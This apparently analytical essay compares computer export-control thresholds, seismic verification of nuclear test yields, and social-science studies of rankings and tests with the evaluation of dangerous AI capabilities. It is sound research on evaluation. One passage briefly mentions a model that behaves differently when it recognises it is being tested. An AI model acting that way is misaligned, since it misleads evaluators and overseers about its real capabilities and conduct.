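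CTP is a theoretical maximum. It leaves out how quickly a computer can fetch data from memory, which often determines how long a real calculation takes. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

### Cutoffs that followed the market

Officials could not use the formula to decide where to put the cutoff, so the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) looked for the speed of the fastest computers that were already too common to control, and for the speeds that important military work required. A sensible cutoff would lie between the two.

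They concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Many US national security applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above, so there was very little room for a cutoff.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put this into effect by sorting countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a licence, while countries such as South Korea and Poland needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. For China, Russia, India and others in the third tier, the cutoff was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Terrorist-supporting countries, such as Iran and Libya, could buy almost no computers. The bureau also deleted the word "supercomputer" from its regulations.

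Officials soon had to raise the third-tier cutoffs.

| Date | Licence needed above | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (civilian), 2,000 (military) | Computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years |
| Mid-2000 | 20,000 (civilian) | Rapid technological change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (all buyers) | An eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS was due in early 2001 |
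| January 2002 | 190,000, up from 85,000 | Availability of such computers |

By 2002, the civilian cutoff mostly reflected what was on sale and was no longer much of a guide to what was dangerous. It had risen 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, but a weapon design that needed 10,000 MTOPS in 1996 didn't need more in 2002. A buyer in China could by then get a machine 19 times as fast as the level at which officials had found "a significant number of strategic applications".

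The argument for raising the threshold was reasonable if such computers really were beyond control, because a licence requirement costs exporters money and protects nobody when a country can buy one anywhere. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found little evidence that the computers were beyond control. The Stanford study had named six factors that make computers hard to control, including their size, their price and how many had been sold, but its limits for them were vague. For example, the number of machines that would be too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. The auditors also found that third-tier countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from non-US suppliers without restrictions. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, and US companies dominated the market, so "widely available" partly meant available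 from the companies that the rules were supposed to restrict.

Officials could not explain the 2,000 MTOPS cutoff for military buyers either, since their own study had concluded that exports of machines twice as fast could not be controlled. After the 1996 change, computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian, and 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally.

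### What the military needed

The government also knew little about what other countries could do with the machines. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart were supposed to assess this, but could describe only US military uses because the government had not systematically gathered data on other countries. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer set out the premises behind the controls in a follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). The controls assumed that people couldn't solve some important military problems properly without such computers, that hostile or worrying countries had the skills to work on those problems, and that some feature of the computers made control possible. The researchers still could not establish which of those countries had the skills.

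They did catalogue US military applications and the computers that ran them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted 172 applications on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 on machines between 20,000 and 28,000, the speeds that the president had just freed from licensing for civilian buyers. The law required the president to report to Congress on all potential military uses at the new level, but the report covered only 22. It also argued that most countries lacked the experience to use the computers for military purposes, but the government had never collected the evidence for this claim.

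Even a complete list would have been only a rough guide. A laboratory might run a program on a 20,000 MTOPS machine because it owned one, even if a slower machine would have been enough. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer warned that a machine may be unable to solve a problem that a lower-rated machine can solve, and may be able to solve one that is run on a higher-rated machine.

An Energy Department study finished in June 1998 found that how much a fast computer helped a nuclear weapons programme depended on the buyer. China would benefit most, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests, because its designers would have to replace explosions with simulations. Russia would gain less because it already had so much data from past tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their May 1998 tests gave them data to work with. A country building its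 first simple bomb could manage with personal computers. In AI testing terms, the same machine gave each buyer a different uplift, and no speed cutoff could account for that.

### Clusters of cheap machines

CTP was based on the assumption that a powerful computer was a single product. By the late 1990s, universities were linking ordinary computers with network cables and free software to divide large calculations among them. A committee advising the Commerce Department reported in 1999 that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the cutoff the president set the following year. Each computer in these clusters was slow enough to export without a licence.

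According to an analysis from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, ignoring clusters of linked computers led to "a false sense of security". The analysis put the cost of linking the computers at only 10% to 30% of their price, and universities around the world taught the necessary programming.

The figure of 70,000 probably overstates what clusters could do. GAO noted that adding up the ratings of the separate machines is inaccurate because their processors spend time distributing work and exchanging results. Livermore estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Clusters also needed more staff, and some calculations can't be divided among processors at all. But a third of a supercomputer's performance was far more than a buyer was supposed to get without a licence.

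GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective and MTOPS "outdated", and described a dozen ideas for change. Several had problems that AI evaluators would recognise. Counting processors would have been simpler, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. A benchmark called Linpack would have measured real performance instead of a theoretical maximum, but the score changed with the operating system, and company representatives expected designers to find ways around any benchmark in the rules. A cutoff tied to the list of the world's 500 fastest computers would have moved with technology automatically. Members of a panel had recommended something similar in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground*, published in 1991, the year CTP took effect, which called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. Such a cutoff would have kept up with the market, but adjusting it automatically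 would not have made the market a better guide to military danger.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement came in April 2006, after the United States and Japan had proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second, and weights it by the type of processor:

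APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + …

R is a processor's peak rate. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and were common in specialised supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) calls the 0.3 weight "a rough approximation", based on how the two kinds of machine performed on a range of applications. It set the cutoff at 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector machine could do about 0.83 trillion operations a second before it needed a licence, while any other machine could do 2.5 trillion.

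In one of the guide's examples, an AMD Opteron processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and does two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion operations a second, so its APP is 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156. The rating of a large machine depends mostly on how its processors are connected.

| Computer | Processors | APP | Above 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of four-processor Opteron servers on an ordinary network | Any number | 0.00624 | No |
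| Cray XT3, with Opterons on Cray's own network | 1,024 | 1.60 | Yes |
| Cray XT3 | 4,096 | 6.39 | Yes |
| Cray X1E, with vector processors | 16 | 0.26 | No |
| Cray X1E | 1,024 | 16.6 | Yes |

A cluster of 1,024 of these servers has 4,096 processors, the same number as the larger Cray XT3, and its processors are just as fast. Yet the Cray's rating is 1,024 times the cluster's. The Cray's network would help with many calculations, but nobody would expect it to make the machine a thousand times as useful.

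That result is absurd as a measure of what a buyer can compute, but it makes more sense as a measure of what the United States could withhold. Anyone could buy servers and network cables, while only a few companies could build the Cray's network. The bureau acknowledged that it had set the cutoff with Chinese clusters in mind, since several were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. After 15 years of trying to rate military potential, the government had settled for a number that identified the products it could still control. That is a defensible aim, but a country could still have a very powerful computer that rated below the cutoff.

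The new cutoff didn't last either. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* describes an increase that the Wassenaar countries agreed to in 2009, and they agreed to another in 2015.

A later rule also reversed one of the main changes of 2006. The bureau had stopped counting arithmetic on short numbers because it could double the CTP of cheap chips without making them much better at scientific work. Under APP, a chip that can't handle 64-bit numbers has a rating of zero. But AI models train mostly on short numbers. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) recounts how the United States brought back an adjustment for word length in 2022 with a measure called Total Processing Performance, then soon revised how to count the bits. The paper proposes measuring computation by the information that passes from its inputs to its outputs, which would put all number formats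 on one scale. This unit would be more consistent, but officials would still have to decide which calculations worried them, and their concern had shifted from bomb simulations to AI.

### The 150-kiloton limit

There had been a separate dispute over the nuclear tests that designers hoped to replace with simulations. On 3 July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was meant to stop both countries from testing very powerful warheads. The two leaders had failed to agree on limits for their nuclear forces and wanted their summit to produce an agreement. The US Senate took 16 years to approve the treaty, but both governments said they would respect the limit.

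Neither could place instruments at the other's test sites, so they had to estimate yields from a distance. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that stations thousands of kilometres away can record. Seismologists use the strength of the P waves, the fast waves that travel through the Earth's interior, to calculate a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so one more unit of magnitude means waves ten times as large.

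Converting magnitude to yield requires a formula based on explosions of known yield. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) explains that the United States had declassified the yields of enough of its tests to produce a formula for its Nevada site. The Soviet Union had published no yields for its main site, Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan.

The Nevada formula doesn't work at Semipalatinsk because the rock is different. Hard or water-soaked rock passes on more of an explosion's energy than dry, porous rock. More importantly, the upper mantle beneath Nevada is relatively hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy, while the older, colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk lets more of it through. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude at the Soviet site.

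### One magnitude, two yields

Seismologists have since used formulas close to these, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Suppose stations record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.0. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula gets log₁₀ Y = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.57, or about 370 kilotons. With the Semipalatinsk formula, log₁₀ Y = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ 2.07, or about 117 kilotons. The same test is therefore far over the limit under the Nevada formula but well within it under the Semipalatinsk formula.

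| Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield by the Semipalatinsk formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 119 kilotons | 34 kilotons |
| 5.8 | 209 | 63 |
| 6.0 | 370 | 117 |
| 6.2 | 653 | 215 |

Any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would have seemed to break the treaty if analysts had used the Nevada formula unadjusted. US analysts allowed for some difference between the sites, so the argument was mostly about how much to subtract from the measured magnitude. The two formulas differ by about 0.4 magnitude units at the treaty limit. An analyst who subtracted only 0.2 would still have put the magnitude 6.0 test at 209 kilotons.

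In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations, though it called the evidence ambiguous. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, referred to "Soviet violations" as fact. Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Marsh, a defence analyst, replied that the charges were incorrect and came from failing to account properly for the geology.

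Seismologists had found a way to check this without Soviet help. Explosions also produce surface waves, which travel along the Earth's outer layers and are less affected by the hot mantle under Nevada. An explosion can distort these waves by releasing natural stress in the surrounding rock, so researchers selected Soviet tests that had released little of it. They estimated the yields of those tests from the surface waves and used the results to work out a P-wave formula for the Soviet site. They found that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 had almost the same yield, close to 150 kilotons.

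This is what one would expect from a country that was testing right up to the limit. It also made false accusations likely. If a test is exactly 150 kilotons and the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, it has a 50% chance of coming out above the limit. With seven such tests and independent errors, the chance that at least one appears to be a violation is

1 − 0.5^7 ≈ 99%

A correct formula would have removed the bias but not this problem. Bomb designers can't predict yields exactly either. According to the encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the two countries agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. This provision was sensible but didn't help much while the two countries disagreed about the size of the breaches.

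### The joint measurements of 1988

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions directly in the Joint Verification Experiment. Each country set off one bomb at its own test site while scientists from the other took measurements. They used seismic stations and a hydrodynamic method, in which an electrical cable runs down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outward faster, so scientists can calculate the yield without knowing anything about the mantle.

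A yield measured this way can also calibrate the distant seismic stations. Suppose the cable shows that an explosion was 120 kilotons, and the stations record a magnitude of 6.01. If the slope of the formula is 0.75, the constant for the site is

6.01 − 0.75 × log₁₀ 120 ≈ 4.45

Analysts can then use this constant for other explosions in similar rock at the same site, including earlier ones. One explosion would leave some uncertainty, but every further measurement would reduce it. Another site, such as the Soviet one on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, would need its own constant. The figures here are illustrative.

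The two governments agreed on a new verification protocol in 1990. It provided for hydrodynamic and seismic measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The governments also exchanged data on their test sites and programmes, which they had never agreed to do before this treaty. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990.

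By then there were few tests left to verify. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, and the United States stopped two years later. The joint measurements had resolved the technical dispute, but only once both governments were willing to let foreign scientists into highly secret sites. Access had been the main obstacle in the early 1980s, because the hydrodynamic method requires people to work close to the bomb.

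### Why capability is harder to calibrate

A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy. The crushed cable and the seismic waves each provide an estimate of the test's yield, so if the two estimates differ, at least one is wrong and scientists can look for the mistake.

AI capability has no agreed unit of this kind. OpenAI's o3 beat most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, while Active Site's trial found no clear benefit for beginners who used models of that generation in a laboratory. Both results could be correct, because answering questions and helping a beginner with lab work are different tasks. Further measurement could not establish which of them is the model's "real" biological capability.

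A developer could still try a more modest calibration by running laboratory trials with several models and working out how much beginners' success rises with each point on the virology test. It could then use the test to predict the results of trials it hadn't run. But the formula would apply only to those tasks and to people with similar training, much as the Nevada formula applied only to Nevada. It would also go out of date, unlike a formula for Semipalatinsk, where the rock doesn't change. A new model may cope better with badly written prompts, and so help beginners more than its test score would predict.

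METR's time horizon comes closest to a common unit, but the hours depend on which people METR times, and hours of software work can't be converted into hours of laboratory work.

AI evaluators also affect what they measure. They often get a higher score by giving the model more tools or more attempts, whereas a seismologist in Norway couldn't change the yield of a Soviet test by using a better instrument. Two honest evaluators can therefore get different results from the same model without either making an error, and they would have to agree on how much effort to use before they could compare their results.

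The 1988 experiment suggests a way to find such differences. OpenAI and Anthropic could each test the same two models, one from each company, on questions that neither company had used in training, and publish their results. If each company got a higher score from its own model than the other company got from that model, outsiders could use the gap to estimate how much the score depends on who does the testing.

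## What fieldwork on testing and counting has found

Official documents on computer speed and nuclear yields record the formulas that governments adopted, but contain much less about how people argued over those formulas or worked around them. Sociologists and anthropologists have studied this side of measurement by interviewing the people who produce and use numbers, and sometimes by observing them at work. Four of these studies, on human rights, law schools, jet engines and nuclear missiles, are closely relevant to AI evaluation. The human-rights study is an ethnography, meaning that the researcher spent a long time among the people being studied. The other three rely on interviews and documents.

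### Putting unlike things on one scale

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry (2016) attended United Nations meetings and interviewed experts for *The Seductions of Quantification*. The book is about indicators, the statistics that governments and international bodies use to compare countries. It describes how people made indicators for violence against women, human trafficking and human rights.

A survey can compare violence in two countries only if it counts the same things in both. Suppose two husbands have each slapped their wives once, but the second had threatened to kill his wife for years beforehand. A survey that lists physical acts records one slap for each woman. This makes their answers comparable but omits the threats that make the second woman's situation more dangerous. Social scientists call this commensuration, which means turning different things into amounts of the same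 thing. Merry argues that it always removes some context and can hide as much as it reveals.

Someone also has to decide what the common scale measures. The US State Department's *Trafficking in Persons Report* ranks countries by how well their governments fight trafficking. Merry objects that the ranking is based on the assumption that prosecuting traffickers is an effective remedy, which overlooks places where families themselves sell women and children. A government could rise in the ranking by convicting more people without reducing the number of victims. In *How big is the trafficking problem*, an article for openDemocracy, she adds that the definition of trafficking favours some policies over others. Counting kidnappings makes police rescues an obvious response, while counting exploited migrant workers better supports labour regulations or different visas.

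An index's results can depend heavily on the people who design it. Suppose country A scores 8 out of 10 for prosecuting traffickers and 3 for protecting victims, while country B scores 4 and 7. Both total 11, so the ranking depends on which score the designers give more weight.

| Weighting | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Both count equally | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Prosecution counts double | 6.3 | 5.0 |
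| Protection counts double | 4.7 | 6.0 |

Both countries stay the same from row to row. A reader who sees only the final ranking would not know that it depended entirely on a judgment about prosecution and protection. *Exposing Indicators' Fragility*, a scholarly appraisal of Merry's work, adds that indicators shift responsibility onto the countries they rank. For example, a poverty indicator gives each poor country a bad score but has no column for the donors whose policies may have contributed to its poverty.

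AI evaluators face the same problem when they ask experts to rate a model's help. Two models might both earn a 2 on Anthropic's scale for saving an expert meaningful time, one by doing a week of routine reading and the other by solving the one step that had stalled the project. An attacker would probably care much more about the second, but both would have the same median score.

### Working to the ranking

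Rankings can also change what they rank. In *Engines of Anxiety*, the sociologists Espeland and Sauder (2016) studied how American law schools responded to the annual *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. They conducted more than 200 interviews with deans, admissions officers and others, and kept them anonymous so that people would speak openly about gaming the rankings.

They found that admissions officers, deans and university presidents had become preoccupied with their school's rank. Many thought raising scores on the standard admission test was the quickest way to move up. A school could do this by recruiting higher-scoring students, but it could also change whose scores counted. For years the ranking used only full-time students' scores, so some schools moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes. In a class of five with scores of 150, 154, 158, 162 and 166, the median is 158.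 If the school makes the two lowest scorers part-time, the full-time median rises to 162, though the same five people are studying there.

Some schools also gave their own graduates temporary jobs around the date when the ranking counted employment. A school's rank could also affect its later ranks without any trickery, because the ranking included a survey of schools' reputations. A judge or dean who knew little about a distant school might rate it by its previous rank, so a small drop one year could contribute to another the next.

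Espeland and Sauder call this reactivity: people change what they do because someone is measuring them. Interviews are a good way to find it, since the published figures look the same whether a school has improved its teaching or reclassified its students. Interviews show less reliably how common each trick was, because people may be readier to describe a rival school's tricks than their own.

Law schools all wanted to rise in the rankings, whereas an AI developer may prefer a low score if a high one would require expensive safeguards. Reacting to a measure can also be useful. When Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its model's training, it may have made the model safer as well as lowering its score.

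A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is also reacting to measurement. The closest parallel at the law schools was probably the temporary jobs, but a dean had to arrange those around the date of the count. A model might change its behaviour without anyone at the company having planned it.

### Whether a test resembles real use

Aircraft mostly hit birds near airports, and their engines have to withstand sucking them in. Downer (2009) explains in *Epistemological Chicken* how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests for this. The essay is based on the rules for the tests and the arguments that regulators, pilots and other critics have had about them, not on time spent with a test crew.

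Engineers fix the engine to an outdoor stand, run it up to maximum climbing speed and fire a dead four-pound bird into it from a compressed-air cannon. For very large engines, they use an eight-pound bird. In separate tests, they fire in eight birds of a pound and a half in quick succession, and then 16 birds of three ounces. The engine fails if it catches fire, breaks apart, throws pieces of blade through its casing or can't be shut down. With the smaller birds, it must also keep at least three-quarters of its power and run for another five minutes.

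Even with these criteria, people have to interpret the result. An engine that seems to have failed may still pass if two birds hit the same blade, which the FAA considers unrepresentative, and an apparent pass may count as a failure if the birds missed the right spot. METR makes similar decisions about runs in which a model cheated.

The larger disagreement is about whether the test is enough like a real bird strike. The rules specify the birds' weight but not their species, so testers often use chickens, which are cheap but rarely involved in real strikes. After a cormorant was sucked into an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline blamed the extensive damage on the bird, which it said was "chunkier" and bonier than others. That explanation was reasonable, because a bird's density affects how much of it hits each blade at once.

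Flocks are harder still to imitate. The test uses sixteen small birds arriving in a neat line to represent a flock, but one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, and another left more than 200 dead gulls at Daytona Beach. The rules require no test with several large birds, although geese fly in flocks and forced an airliner to land in the Hudson River in January 2009.

Critics also want the cannon to fire birds at 250 knots, the usual speed limit for aircraft at low altitude, instead of 200. The FAA replies that the lower speed probably puts more stress on the critical part of the blade, so a faster bird would make the test easier. The pilots' association calls this an unproven assumption. Engineers could run more tests at both speeds, but they still wouldn't know whether a chicken and a test stand resemble a goose and an aeroplane. Downer thinks both sides of all these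 arguments ultimately rely on assumptions that nobody has tested and perhaps nobody could.

Simplifying the real situation lets testers control it and understand the result, but each simplification gives people a reason to doubt that the result applies outside the test. Active Site's trial was closer to real laboratory work than a virology exam is, but it had to simplify too. With any design, testers must judge which differences from the real situation matter, and they can give a difference too much weight or too little.

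### Certainty and distance

Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is a history of how the United States and the Soviet Union learned to guide nuclear missiles. MacKenzie, a sociologist, drew on documents and 140 interviews, mostly with guidance-system designers, military officers and defence officials, including former US defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger.

Missile accuracy mattered politically because it affects what a missile can be used for. A missile that lands a kilometre off target can still destroy a city, but one aimed at an enemy missile in a concrete silo has to land much closer. A country with very accurate missiles might therefore be planning to strike first.

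The usual measure of missile accuracy is circular error probable, the radius of a circle that should contain half the warheads. US crews tested their long-range missiles by firing them from California to a lagoon in the Marshall Islands, but in a war the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic. Gravity varies slightly from place to place, so critics argued that warheads on the untested route might all drift in the same direction. Defenders of the figures replied that they had mapped gravity well enough to correct for it.

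A shared drift could cause many more warheads to miss. Suppose half of a missile's warheads land within 200 metres of the target in tests, with errors that follow a bell curve in each direction. If the wartime route shifted the average landing point 300 metres to one side, only about one warhead in six would land within 200 metres of the target, even though the warheads would be as tightly grouped as before. Test flights to the Marshall Islands could not rule this out, however many there were, and neither country would fire test missiles over the Arctic at the other.

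MacKenzie noticed that the engineers who produced the figures had some doubts about them, because they knew how many assumptions they rested on. Officials and officers who used the figures and were committed to the missile programme were the most confident. People who distrusted the whole enterprise or supported a rival weapon, such as bombers, had the greatest doubts. Uncertainty therefore starts fairly high among those closest to the work, dips in the middle and rises again with distance. MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough and gave a 1998 chapter the same title.

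He offered the curve as a sketch based on his interviews, and its "distance" combines knowledge with loyalty, because the people furthest away differed from the others in both. As a result, the pattern is hard to disprove even though examples are easy to find. Still, the curve gives a plausible reason why doubts could disappear as a result moves through an organisation. For example, a manager or journalist who read only the summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 would have missed the doubts about CB-1 in the detailed section.

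Checking for a certainty trough in AI evaluation would take fairly little work. A researcher could show the same results to the staff who produced them, the executives who decide on releases, and outside critics, then ask each person how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold.

### Whether a number that people made can be right

One objection applies to all four studies. Showing that committees, companies and rivalries influenced a number doesn't show that it is wrong, because people make every measurement, including the correct ones. Somebody chose the thermometer's scale, and a factory could profit from selling it, but it can still detect a fever. *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) recalls how heated this argument became in the 1990s, when scientific realists and social critics of science fought over how facts come to be accepted.

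*Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes a passage in which MacKenzie himself asks whether we would reach "a solid foundation of technical fact" if we dug deep enough. He answers that someone with enough knowledge and motive can reopen almost any technical result, because tests always rely on assumptions about how closely they resemble real use. Whether anyone does so depends partly on who would gain. This explains why people disputed missile accuracy for so long, but it doesn't establish whether the missiles would have hit their targets.

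Downer concedes that modern air travel is indisputably safe, since engines regularly swallow birds with little trouble and nearly all flights land safely. He also thinks an occasional ditching is probably acceptable in exchange for efficient engines. But he denies that we could have learned from the tests alone that flying is safe, because he thinks we can't really know a complex machine until we have long experience with it.

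That answer is persuasive for aircraft but less so for AI. Airlines fly the same type of engine for decades, and most failures harm at most one planeload of people. Developers replace their leading models within months, so experience with one may be little help in judging the next. Dangerous-capability evaluations are also meant to identify the risk of a catastrophe before one has happened. Years without an AI-assisted biological attack would be some evidence of safety, but mostly of the safety of earlier models.

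Merry doesn't want governments to stop counting. Her book covers the usefulness of indicators as well as their limits, as Harvey (2020) notes in a review for the UK Women's Budget Group. She thinks indicators work best alongside detailed accounts from people who know the place. Espeland and Sauder's argument holds even if the rankings are accurate, because the harm comes from what a school did to get a median of 162, even when that figure is correct.

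The objection is right that describing where a number came from doesn't refute it. Fieldwork can show where a mistake might be, but someone then has to check whether it is there and how large it is. Rodriguez and colleagues did both when they questioned the coding of Active Site's cloning results and went back to the participants' notebooks.

### Studies of people who evaluate AI

Dangerous-capability testing has no widely known equivalent of Merry's work. Researchers have interviewed AI evaluators, and evaluators have written about their own work, but hardly anyone seems to have published direct observations of a team choosing tasks, arguing about scores and agreeing on the wording of a conclusion.

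*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant interviews, with 16 people who had run human uplift studies in areas including biosecurity and cybersecurity. Randomised trials assume that the treatment and the comparison stay the same, but the interviewees said that models change during a study, participants get better at using them, and people in the control group may come across AI anyway. The paper also reports some partial solutions, such as shared libraries of standard tasks and careful records of which model and test versions each study used. Shen Zhou Hong, who led the Active Site trial, is a co-author. Such experience helps an interviewer ask good questions, though an outsider might be quicker to question whether these trials are worth running.

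*Audit Cards* (2025) includes half-hour interviews with eight people, among them outside evaluators, an evaluation developer at a large AI company and a government official. The interviews were meant to gather opinions on a standard form for reporting how an evaluation was done, so they give only a limited view of the interviewees' daily work.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks on more ordinary subjects, such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Those who worked in industry said their companies did not rely on published benchmarks for important decisions and instead used internal tests, product usage records, complaints and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One developer had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether anyone used it.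 Another thought companies published such benchmarks partly for public relations, and a third worried that the benchmarks give developers "a false sense" of safety.

These doubts fit MacKenzie's observation that the people who make a number often trust it less than those who use it. But the sample was only five people, whom the researchers found through social media and their own contacts. The finding about published benchmarks may also not extend to dangerous capabilities, since Anthropic and OpenAI both use questions from the Virology Capabilities Test in their assessments.

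Li and colleagues also found that benchmark developers disagree about what low agreement between raters means. One developer had organised several rounds of discussion and marking because even clinical psychiatrists could not agree on which answers were harmful, and he thought this had to be resolved before anyone could use the benchmark. Another thought that low agreement could reflect the subject itself, because stereotypes, for example, differ between cultures. The split among Anthropic's three chemists over Mythos 5.1 can be read in the same two ways. The single zero may be a poor rating that rater training would correct, or it may be evidence that the model is useless for some kinds of chemistry.

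Studies of red-teaming have covered more people. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews about how people build collections of harmful prompts. It concludes that the people building them partly decide what counts as harm when they define the task, write the prompts and judge the results. *Organization Matters* (2025) covers 15 people from technology companies, universities, government projects and independent firms, and excludes work that did not involve harm to users. An earlier essay, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), called on social scientists to study the testers' values, working conditions and psychological wellbeing.

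Companies can also use evaluations for purposes that have little to do with measurement. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how people test products that use language models, found that practitioners sometimes used results to argue for continued funding or to show compliance with the EU AI Act. The study doesn't cover frontier developers' decisions about dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't show whether something similar happens when a safety team needs staff or a product team wants a release date.

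Sociologists have also studied AI safety as a profession. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's annual meeting in August 2026, combines three studies. The first examines how published experiments make speculative risks from rogue AI concrete, such as by setting up a small-scale version of the danger or showing that a behaviour happens at least once. The second maps who writes papers with whom, and the third analyses job advertisements. Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser had 168 advertisements when they discussed this work at Stanford in March 2025, all from the careers site of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact work. Employers wanted people who could combine academic rigour with the pace of industry, and independent thinking with teamwork.

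The paper describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments exchange people, money and ideas. It argues that the contradictions in this arrangement are productive and shouldn't be dismissed as immaturity or deception. They may help the field grow, but the same arrangement can also make its test results harder to trust. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with that developer, which is close to Grill's worry about conflicts of interest. Evidence that people move between these organisations, such as papers and job advertisements, doesn't establish whether anyone softened a finding.

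At least one ethnography has studied the wider AI safety community. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues (2024) observed its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found close networks that relied heavily on trust and reputation. In biology, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on a small pilot that involved watching people use AI at the bench. The pilot had too few participants for a statistically significant result, and the paper recommends that future studies focus on how AI helps instead of only whether it does. Neither study followed evaluators as they decided what a model could do.

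METR's staff came closer during their weeks at Anthropic, but they were there to estimate how much AI had sped up research. An ethnographer would have asked other questions, such as who first suggested the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2, whether that person had already seen the scores, and whether anyone argued that the model had crossed the threshold. In system cards, companies give the reasons they settled on and rarely mention the ones they rejected.

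Developers have good reasons to be careful about who observes their evaluations, which involve details about weapons, unreleased models and methods that competitors would like to have. But they have begun to let more outsiders in. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September to embedding independent evaluators with "employee-like" access, and that tensions over what the evaluators may publish soon followed. An ethnographer would have the same difficulty, since a company that can veto passages about its internal disagreements could remove most of what the ethnographer came to study. A workable agreement might let the company withhold technical details that would help an attacker or a competitor, while the researcher keeps the right to publish how staff reached their decisions.
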